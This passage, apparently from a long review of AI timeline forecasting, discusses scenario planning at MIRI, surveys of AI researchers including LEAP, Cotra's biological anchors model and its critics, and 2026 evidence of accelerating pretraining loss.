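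Naik's remaining argument was that other fields rely more on scenarios as they look further ahead. Climate scientists use them for emissions, the Congressional Budget Office for budgets, and energy companies for demand. Naik granted that some people might choose scenarios because they feared being wrong or were uncomfortable with numbers. This is the weakest part of his case, because a method's popularity is weak evidence that it works, and he had already found almost no research on whether scenarios do.

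Naik had no formal scenario analysis of AGI to offer as a model, so he listed looser substitutes, such as Yudkowsky's 93-page report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. These mostly discussed what an AGI would eventually be like rather than what would happen over the next ten years. His post didn't include a sample set of scenarios for AI either, so readers had to trust that the method would produce something useful.

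### Two comments

Eleven years later, the post had a score of 2 and two comments. Naik's concluding post, which appeared five days after it and gave general advice on forecasting, had a score of 14.

One commenter, Lalartu, complained that futurists never learn from their mistakes and suggested the more specific question of when computers will be better than people at developing AI. This was good advice for forecasters, and Forethought's three dates from 2026 are for a very similar milestone, the full automation of AI research.

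The other commenter, jbash, asked why Naik couldn't recommend both methods. The question is hard to answer because Naik had already said that near-term forecasts were worth recording and that scenario teams make forecasts anyway. His claim was about how to divide effort between the two methods. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* later presented scenarios as a complement to forecasting, which avoids the objection.

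Jbash also thought Naik had criticized forecasting more convincingly than he had defended scenarios. Perhaps neither method worked, jbash suggested, and if so, using neither would be better than falsely believing that one understood the future. Jbash ended by asking whether any of this would affect what Naik did. A planner at Shell could have cited a decision about a refinery, but Naik had not named any decision at MIRI that scenarios might change.

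### What MIRI did next

By then, MIRI had decided to do less work of this kind. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), published six weeks before Naik's post, it said it would finish a few projects in "strategic research", its term for work on questions such as when AI will arrive. It would then leave most of that research to the Future of Humanity Institute and others, and concentrate on the mathematics of making advanced AI safe.

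MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) reports that the number of full-time technical researchers rose from one to four and that MIRI cut back its strategic research "as planned". MIRI also gave up most of its expert interviews, which seemed to be yielding less and less. It would keep contributing articles to AI Impacts only until the money donors had earmarked for that work ran out. Naik left in August 2014 for a full-time job elsewhere and later wrote that he believed MIRI would no longer sponsor work like his.

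MIRI planned to cut strategic research before Naik made his argument, so the cut can't have been a response to it. The cut applied to forecasting as much as to scenarios. MIRI attributed it to progress on its technical problems, other groups' success at reaching the public, and reports that AI researchers were asking for a technical agenda. None of these reasons depended on a date for AGI or on a scenario.

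Neither document mentions scenario planning, so they don't explain why MIRI didn't adopt it. The 2014 review lists 15 strategic analyses among MIRI's publications. The list omits Naik's July 25 post but includes his concluding one, *Tentative tips for people engaged in an exercise*. In that post, Naik called his impression of AI forecasting "insular", said his posts on other fields were based on rather superficial research, and repeated a mild version of the advice, that one could make a reasonable case for scenarios.

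The change of priorities is the best-supported explanation. Naik's departure probably mattered as well, since it left nobody at MIRI responsible for pursuing the idea. His guess that rationalists liked numbers because they can be proved wrong may be right about LessWrong in general, but nothing in MIRI's plan or review shows that this influenced the institute. The post's low score doesn't show it either, since readers may have disagreed with the post or not read it.

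### Muehlhauser's conversation with a scenario planner

Muehlhauser stepped down as MIRI's director in May 2015 and joined Open Philanthropy. That October, he published a short study of AI timelines (Muehlhauser 2015) to inform the funder's work on the risks of advanced AI. He did no new literature search for it but had followed the small field since 2011. He wrote that much of the best recent work came from Katja Grace and Paul Christiano at AI Impacts. So timeline forecasting reached a major funder even though MIRI had stopped giving it priority.

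He had not dismissed scenarios, and in April 2016 he interviewed George Wright, a University of Strathclyde professor who had co-written a book on scenario thinking. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. George Wright* (2016) records Wright's view that long-term probabilistic forecasting was extremely unlikely to succeed, and that scenarios were therefore more useful for planning. Wright added that planners have nothing like a Brier score to compare scenario methods, so they choose whichever one seems practical and suits the situation.

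Before the call, Muehlhauser had emailed Wright a list of nine criteria and asked whether he knew of anyone who met them. Muehlhauser wanted people who had looked at least ten years ahead, spread probability over several scenarios, and used the result to decide which plans to start immediately. They also needed to have worked between about 1970 and 2000, so he could check how they had done. Wright knew of nobody, partly because long-term forecasters had not been precise enough for anyone to judge them.

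Muehlhauser was looking for a combination of the two methods, much like the one RAND and Metaculus proposed ten years later. But by asking for probabilities, he ruled out most scenario planners. The notes don't record what he thought of Wright's answers. Later that year, he scored the forecasts in Herman Kahn's list of 100 technologies.

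## Surveys of AI researchers

MIRI gave up most of its expert interviews in 2014, but others kept asking AI researchers when they expected human-level AI, using questionnaires that reached many more people. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner et al., 2020) counted twelve major surveys of experts and non-experts since 2006.

Surveys suited AI safety while the field was young. In the early 2010s, the people who warned about advanced AI were mostly philosophers, bloggers and a few programmers, and a skeptic could dismiss their predicted dates for its arrival as the views of enthusiasts. A date from several hundred machine learning researchers, most of whom had no connection with AI safety, was harder to dismiss. Unlike a set of scenarios, a survey also produced a single year that a journalist or grantmaker could repeat.

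### Four surveys

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the first influential survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Bostrom used the results in *Superintelligence*.

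In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues began a second series of surveys, which defined HLMI more strictly as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | People contacted | Replies | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
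|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | Attendees of AI conferences, a Greek AI association, 100 highly cited authors | 170 (31%) | 2040 | Not asked |
| Grace, 2016 | Authors at two machine learning conferences | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 |
| Grace, 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| Grace, 2023 | Authors at six conferences and journals | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |

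Grace's definition is much harder to meet, so the jump from 2040 to 2061 doesn't show that researchers became more cautious after 2013. In her surveys, the date for HLMI hardly moved in six years and then moved 13 years closer in one. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two rounds. The date for full automation moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier. The 2023 results didn't appear in a journal until October 2025, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still described that round as the latest large survey.

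### Sixty-nine years between two questions

In the 2023 round, the forecast date for full automation of labor was 69 years later than the date for HLMI. Full automation, as Grace defined it, should come no later than HLMI, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. For both questions, respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain some of the gap but does not match those instructions.

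Grace's team put the two questions to different, randomly chosen respondents, so none of them had to notice the conflict. Tversky and Kahneman had divided their forecasters in Istanbul in the same way. Before the people asked about labor gave their forecasts, they considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named one they expected to be among the last automated, which probably led them to think about the hardest cases. In Tetlock's Canadian exercise, experts who listed several routes to a breakup thought it more likely, because any one route would be enough. But full automation requires every occupation to be automated, so it seems further away the more occupations people consider.

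The form of the question also affects the dates people give. Grace's team asked some respondents for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and others for the chance within a set period, such as 20 years. The second version tends to produce later dates. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

That is as large as the change between 2022 and 2023. The change is still informative because the two rounds used nearly the same wording, so any bias from the wording should have affected both. The surveys are therefore better evidence for researchers' shift toward earlier AI forecasts than for any particular date. Yet people quote the date, usually 2047, rather than the shift.

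### Who answers, and how well they forecast

About five in six of the people Grace's team contacted in 2022 and 2023 did not reply. A low response rate can bias the results if those who answer think differently from those who don't, and there are signs that the two groups differ. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, note that researchers in theoretical AI were more likely to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey and were also more worried about AI's effects. The people who answered Grace's 2016 survey had spent less time in the field and been cited less than those who didn't.

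The mix of respondents can greatly change a survey's results. In 2016, researchers from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 30 years, while those from North America expected it in 74.

Even a perfect sample would show only what AI researchers believe. They know how current systems work but get almost no feedback on predictions about the whole field, a complaint Armstrong and Sotala made about experts in general. Respondents in 2016 also gave dates for nearer milestones, some of which have now passed. They expected AI to write a good high school history essay by about 2026, but chatbots could do that by 2023.

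Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Knowledge of the subject apparently helped, at least over a year or two. Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says his own forecasts were also too slow.

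### What a poll leaves out

In a Delphi study, the technique that Helmer helped develop at RAND, respondents see a summary of the other answers and can revise their own, which a one-off poll doesn't allow. If Grace's two groups had gone through a second round together, some of them would surely have asked how HLMI could arrive in 2047 but full automation only in 2116. However, a Delphi study takes more of the experts' time, and people may move toward the majority without having learned anything.

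Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran a small Delphi study on which questions and methods AI forecasters should prioritize. They invited 32 experts, including two with foresight experience, and 15 answered four open questions. The organizers grouped the answers and sent them back for comment, and 12 of the 15 then rated each item from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. One of the groups of questions was "Concrete scenarios". The open questions let experts raise subjects the organizers had not chosen, which respondents could not do when Grace's survey asked them for a year.

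Interviews for a scenario exercise can also explore the reasons behind a forecast. An interviewer might ask a researcher who says 2047 what has to happen first, what could delay it by twenty years, and what the first sign of a delay would be. The answers could give a planning team critical uncertainties and signposts. But they are difficult to combine, and an interviewer who talks to twenty people has to choose whose account to develop, while a survey of 2,778 people avoids that choice by leaving out the reasons.

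### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, tried to fix several of these problems with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which started in June 2025 with money from Open Philanthropy and others. Murphy and colleagues describe a panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison.

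LEAP surveys the same people every month for at least three years, so it can show whether individuals change their minds. It specifies in advance how it will judge each question, and it pays participants partly for accuracy, using scoring rules such as Brier's. Earlier surveys paid the same regardless of accuracy. Participants also explain their forecasts. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, in which explanations averaged 92 words.

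The panel's makeup still depends on which experts agree to join. Fewer than a tenth of the roughly 4,000 people on the organizers' lists are members. Giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of expert left the main results unchanged, but weighting can correct only for differences that the organizers can observe.

LEAP also included a question based on scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI drafts emails and short stories, while in the rapid one it runs publishing companies and does years of research in days or weeks. Forecasters estimated what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues originally presented as a 23% chance of that scenario. The two are different, because a forecaster who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid"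 may also be sure that most will choose something else. After a reader pointed this out, the organizers corrected both their report and the Forecasting Research Institute's forum post, *Introducing LEAP*.

In its eighth survey, in April and May 2026, LEAP asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median forecast for the year of that agreement, assuming it happened, was 2050.

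This implies a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050, not 50%, because multiplying the two medians gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The experts' upper quartile was 2065, so the overall chance probably reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065. The 2050 date is close to Grace's 2047, but the two aren't directly comparable because her definition included physical work.

Experts had also slightly raised their estimates of AI's overall impact since 2025. On a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the average expert's expected score for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06. They may still have underestimated how quickly AI was improving. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The evaluator METR had already published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May.

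### The Millennium Prize question

In its second survey, in August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem" by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. The median expert in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and another quarter gave at most 30%.

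The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was also Armstrong and Sotala's example of a breakthrough whose date nobody could estimate. On November 20, 2026, 14 months after the survey closed, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the company's AI, Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs. OpenAI had released a solution to another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September.

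In any ordinary sense, then, AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, but LEAP's question has a narrower test. The answer is yes only if the Clay institute credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. Help is substantial if most of a panel of five specialists agree that AI's part was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it.

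The condition requiring substantial help should be easy to meet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The condition requiring a report from Clay is harder to meet. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on December 4, called the announcement of a verified proof "a moment of enormous historic significance", but said that a rigorous human understanding was still some way off and defended the institute's "unhurried" evaluation. LEAP's organizers had apparently not ruled on the question by then.

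They could reasonably count Clay's statement as a credible report, since the question does not require Clay to award the prize. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped write the LEAP paper, read the question more strictly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that Clay considers a problem solved only after publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. He therefore gave a 2% chance for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

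On Mayland's reading, the answer for 2027 will be no even though Alpöge and Claude found the proof in 2026. The answer for 2030 would depend on how quickly Clay makes the award, and the previous award took more than seven years. The table shows the median expert's possible Brier scores on the modern scale.

| Deadline | Median expert | Score if the answer is yes | Score if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
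| End of 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The same experts could score very well or very badly on the 2027 question, depending on how the organizers interpret one sentence. The 2040 forecasts are a fairer test of how well they understood AI, because a two-year wait hardly matters over 15 years. If the answer is yes, an expert who said 81% will score 0.04 and one who said 30% will score 0.49.

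The explanations suggest why some forecasts were low. Some experts thought that current AI could apply known techniques but not invent the concepts these problems needed, and that progress would require entirely new architectures. Others cited the base rate of one solution in 25 years. One quoted the Clay institute's president, a distinguished mathematician, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Those who gave high forecasts often relied on a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind, who had an interest in sounding confident, that his company might solve one within a year and a half. OpenAI solved one first, about 20 months after he said this.

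This is only one question, and its three deadlines depend on much the same events, so it can't show that the low forecasters were badly calibrated. But together with the METR forecast and Todd's comparison, it suggests that experts in 2025 tended to expect too little of AI in the near term.

Other forecasters did no better on this question. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was almost the same as the experts'. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) required AI to work independently and publish in a peer-reviewed journal. Its median in mid-2026 was December 2035, though only 17 people had made forecasts. A separate Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was about 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz cautions that many users had not updated their forecasts, so the crowd probably expected a somewhat earlier date.

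For someone planning in 2025, the disagreement among the experts was more useful than their median of 60%. A quarter of them gave 81% or more and a quarter gave 30% or less, so a university deciding how to train mathematicians had good reason to prepare for both outcomes. The university also needed to know when AI would be able to find such proofs, but LEAP's question combined that with how long Clay would take to confirm one. Mayland suspected that Clay's rules explained some of the low forecasts for 2030, though it's impossible to tell how many from the percentages alone. An interviewer could have asked about finding a proof and confirming it separately.

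## Biological anchors and other compute-based timelines

A respondent to Grace's survey can answer 2047 without explaining where the number came from. Other forecasters have tried to calculate a date from measurable quantities, mainly how much computation a given sum of money buys and how fast that amount is growing.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a well-known early compute-based forecast in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He started with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs did similar work and he knew roughly how much computing they needed. He scaled this up to the whole brain and got about 10 trillion operations per second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil used a figure a thousand times higher and predicted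 human-level machines by 2029.

Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure soon after 2000, but nobody knew what program to run on them. He and Kurzweil had estimated only the computation needed to run a mind, and finding the right program takes computation too. AI developers now find it by training a neural network, which means giving the network enormous numbers of examples and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Training takes far more computation than running the finished model for a few seconds, so later forecasters asked how much computation it would take to train human-level AI.

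### Open Philanthropy's own forecast

Muehlhauser's 2015 study for Open Philanthropy had relied on existing research. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Biological Anchors*, the foundation had about $20 billion and probably most of the money in AI safety, so it badly wanted to get its decisions right. It asked Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher on its staff, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive.

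*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) forecasts "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that could speed up the world economy's growth about tenfold, from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. This is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI. The report grew out of discussions with two technical advisers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei (later a co-founder of Anthropic). Cotra posted it as a draft on LessWrong in September 2020. In the announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she asked readers not to share the report's main graphics on social media, because its conclusions were not yet the foundation's official view.

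### From brains to training runs

Cotra estimated that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, based on a study by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many, because human designs were probably less efficient than the brain. The ratio of computation to parameters is fairly stable across existing neural networks, and it implied that the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

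Her formula for the cost of training such a model is

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α

Here *F* is the computation the model uses per second of its own experience, and *P* is its number of parameters. The model needs *KP*^α training examples, where *K* and α are estimated from existing networks. Cotra put α at about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples.

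*H* is the "effective horizon length", roughly how much experience a model needs before it gets feedback on how well it did. A model that answers customer service calls gets feedback within minutes, and probably much sooner, since much of its job is producing sensible English. A model that learns new professions might need months of experience for each example. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. She therefore used three neural network hypotheses with different horizons and added three others.

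| Anchor | Assumption | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles a child growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback within 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after 9 hours to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
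| Evolution | Training repeats the work of natural selection | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Even more computation is necessary | Not estimated | 10% |

Some of these estimates are very rough. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor's nervous system did as much computing as that of a nematode, a tiny worm, at about 10,000 FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they would perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons.

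The lifetime anchor starts from 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 32 years, or about a billion seconds. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, partly because AI models learn from far more data than people do. A person would need about 100 lifetimes to read the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model.

Cotra also corrected for what companies had already tried. Google's sister company DeepMind had spent about $1 million and 10²³ FLOP to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. If a training run of that size could produce transformative AI, she reasoned, some company would already have done it. She ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and partly discounted those up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and raised its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

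Cotra chose the weights by judgment and acknowledged that they depended on intuitions, which differ from person to person. She assumed that if all the anchors were too low, transformative AI would not arrive this century.

Cotra's six anchors resemble a set of scenarios, since each describes a world in which something different makes intelligence hard to build. A scenario team would have kept them separate, but Cotra weighted them and merged them into one distribution. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, an April 2020 review by the economist David Roodman, mainly criticizes the draft's "ecumenical" approach.

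### From computation to a date

Cotra projected three trends to turn a training requirement into a date. Chips improve, so a dollar buys more computation. Companies spend more on their largest training runs. Researchers find better algorithms, so a model can reach the same performance with less computation. Her best guess was that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and the requirement would halve every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it came to about 1% of the largest national economy.

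An example with invented numbers shows how the trends combine. Suppose training transformative AI takes 10 orders of magnitude (10 billion times) more computation than anyone can afford today. If affordable computation grows tenfold every 3 years, that closes about 0.333 orders of magnitude of the gap each year. If the requirement also halves every 2.5 years, that closes another log₁₀(2)/2.5 ≈ 0.120 each year. The gap therefore closes after 10/(0.333 + 0.120), or about 22 years.

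| Assumption | Years until the gap closes |
|---|---|
| As above | 22.0 |
| Requirement a thousand times higher | 28.7 |
| Requirement a thousand times lower | 15.4 |
| Requirement falls to a third every year | 12.3 |

Changing the compute requirement by a factor of a thousand moves the forecast date by only about 6.6 years, while faster algorithmic progress moves it by almost ten. Two forecasters can therefore disagree widely about what brains and nematodes imply for the requirement and still give similar dates, if they agree about trends such as algorithmic progress.

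Cotra did this calculation with a distribution of possible requirements. For each year, she estimated how much computation the best-funded project could afford and how far better algorithms would have lowered the requirement. The probability of transformative AI by that year is the share of the distribution at or below the amount of computation the project can afford. For example, when the project can afford the median requirement under the medium-horizon anchor, the probability under that anchor is 50%. The probability is higher under the lifetime anchor and lower under the evolution anchor, and the overall figure is the weighted sum of the probabilities under each anchor.

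### Results and errors

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gave her 2020 results as roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. By 2022 she had moved her own median to about 2040 and the chance by 2036 to about 35%, partly because she now thought AI that automated AI research would be enough to be transformative.

Several of the model's inputs can already be compared with outcomes, though a forecast for 2050 can't be scored yet. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) discusses a 2025 report card in which John Crox used Epoch AI data to assess a later version of the model. The table shows how many times larger each quantity became per year. Effective compute is the amount of computation available, adjusted for better algorithms.

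| | Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Cotra and Tom Davidson, who built the later version, were fairly close on spending and the price of computation, and they more or less foresaw the giant data centers of the 2020s. But they greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra had based her estimate mainly on one paper about image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, halved about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress on transformative AI, because researchers couldn't directly optimize a system that nobody had built. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as AlexNet's. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the model's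 other three main components.

A rough calculation puts the effect of the mistake at about ten years. The gap between GPT-3's training run, at about 10²³ FLOP, and the medium-horizon anchor's median is about 11.5 orders of magnitude. It closes in about 21 years if growth is 3.6 times a year, and in about 11 years if growth is 10.7 times a year. Cotra's own date was later than the 21-year figure implies because she expected the growth in spending to slow down. Davidson's version of the model gave AGI in 2030 when Crox put Epoch AI's figures into it.

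Astral Codex Ten presents this as encouraging, since correcting one or two inputs makes Cotra's 2020 model agree with today's forecasts. But those forecasts are unconfirmed because AGI has not arrived. Many of the forecasters also learned to think about timelines partly from her model, so the agreement isn't independent evidence that the method works.

The model's forecast was also overconfident, giving less than a 10% chance of a date as early as today's median forecasts. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research pointed out a likely reason in 2022. Cotra had used wide distributions for the training requirement but single values for key trends such as algorithmic progress. As the toy example shows, those trends can matter more than the training requirement. The blogger nostalgebraist had similarly complained that a seemingly complicated model depended on one or two guesses.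 Nostalgebraist mainly worried about Moore's law but also mentioned the thin evidence on algorithms.

### Have such anchors always misled?

In a 2021 essay, Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach, calling biology-inspired timelines "the trick that never works". His main argument was that the computation AI needs depends on which algorithms people know, so the computation a brain uses reflects the brain's design and is very weak evidence of how much a machine that works differently would need. Moravec's forecast of 2010 had already proved wrong, and Yudkowsky expected researchers to discover new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant.

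In Scott Alexander's paraphrase of the dispute over *Bio Anchors*, Yudkowsky predicts that two years before the end of the world somebody will publish another biological estimate that puts AGI 30 years away. Cotra's median was 30 years away when she published it. Armstrong and Sotala had found a similar pattern, with predictions that put AI 16 to 25 years away. Alexander has Cotra's side reply that her method would also have given a date around 2050 if applied earlier, so its date had not kept moving back.

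In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky argued that most of Yudkowsky's critique attacked assumptions that Cotra had explicitly not made. He also defended the model in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, though he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. He thought it unlikely that anyone would create transformative AI through one giant training run that used trial and error on very long tasks. He expected many narrower systems to spread through the economy, attract money and produce data until together they could automate much of science. The model also did not account for the difficulty of finding suitable training data, which could delay AI, or the possibility of a breakthrough inspired by neuroscience, which could speed it up.

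Karnofsky contrasted Cotra's model with climate modeling, in which scientists try to include every major factor that could raise or lower the temperature. Cotra's model left out factors that were almost certain to matter, so he used it only to decide which probabilities were reasonable.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathize with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10–50% |
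| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33–90% |

He reasoned that by 2060 companies would be "swimming in compute", able to afford almost any training run that seemed necessary, and would have had 40 years to solve other problems.

These ranges are about as wide as the ones Muehlhauser proposed in 2013, and they are no more useful for choosing between plans. They were enough for Karnofsky, who wanted to decide how seriously to take his argument about the most important century. But the upper limit for 2036 now looks too low. Sarma and colleagues report that central estimates for AGI from compute-based models now fall in the 2030s. Transformative AI is a stricter standard, but someone who expects it soon after AGI could easily put its probability by 2036 above 50%.

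Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late. But the new kind of AI he thought might make the calculation irrelevant has not appeared, and progress since 2020 has come largely from more computation and better ways of using it. As Astral Codex Ten read him, he had argued that AI would arrive before the 2050s either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because something replaced it, and deep learning did succeed quickly.

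*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* is more critical, arguing that estimating the required computation was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It adds that Kokotajlo, who praised the model, discarded the biological anchors and used his own estimates. The comparison between growing effective compute and an uncertain requirement remained in use, but the comparisons with genomes and worms saw little further use.

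### Later models

Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy added a feedback loop. As AI takes over more of AI research, better chips and algorithms arrive sooner, which produces more capable AI. This moved the median date of AGI from 2053 to 2043. Davidson focused on takeoff speed, measured as the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His central estimate was about three years. A planner could use that figure without believing any particular date, because it indicates how much time a government would have to react once AI had begun to replace office workers.

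Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, doesn't rely on biology. It estimates how much computation would make a model's writing so close to human writing that an ideal judge would need a very long passage to tell them apart. In 2025 Epoch AI released GATE, an economic model that users can adjust online. GATE links effective compute to the share of work that AI can automate, and then to economic growth, which pays for more computation. It describes a whole path for the economy but mostly leaves out governments and their disputes.

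Other modelers have built simpler models. Thomas Kwa's February 2026 model, published in METR's *Notes*, is based on the more complex AI Futures Model but has only eight parameters. It predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. With so few parameters, it is easier to find the one that determines the date, which was difficult with Cotra's report of over 200 pages.

### A break in the trend

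All these models assume that past rates of progress are a reasonable guide to the next few years. In November 2026, OpenAI published data that test this assumption. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that AI companies should compare how well their models predict text and use the results in shared safety standards. It included OpenAI's results back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT.

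The measure is called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, and lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers show the model the first three words and check the probability it gives to "chocolate". They take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, repeat this for every word or word fragment, and average the results. A model that always gives the right answer a 50% chance has a loss of about 0.69, and one that always gives it an 80% chance, about 0.22.

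*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written with Tom Cunningham at METR, where Cotra now works, examined 13 OpenAI models. OpenAI had tested each model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The typical probability a model assigned to the right answer therefore rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 17% a year afterward.

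Someone who had extended the line from 2022 through 2025 would have missed this change. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss as much as about five years at the old one. Cotra's 2020 model extrapolated computation and efficiency, not loss. But loss falls when companies use more computation or use it more efficiently, so a sudden drop suggests that at least one of those trends also changed at OpenAI.

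The reason for the change is disputed. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing for two years to scale up this stage of training, and that its accumulated research and unused computing power then produced gains all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, which fits that account. Mowshowitz also reports Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement, because the test sample was small and OpenAI had changed how its models divide text into fragments, which can affect the scores. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artifact.

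Loss also leaves out much of what makes recent models capable. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in the response *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two such indices don't show the break that appears in the loss data.

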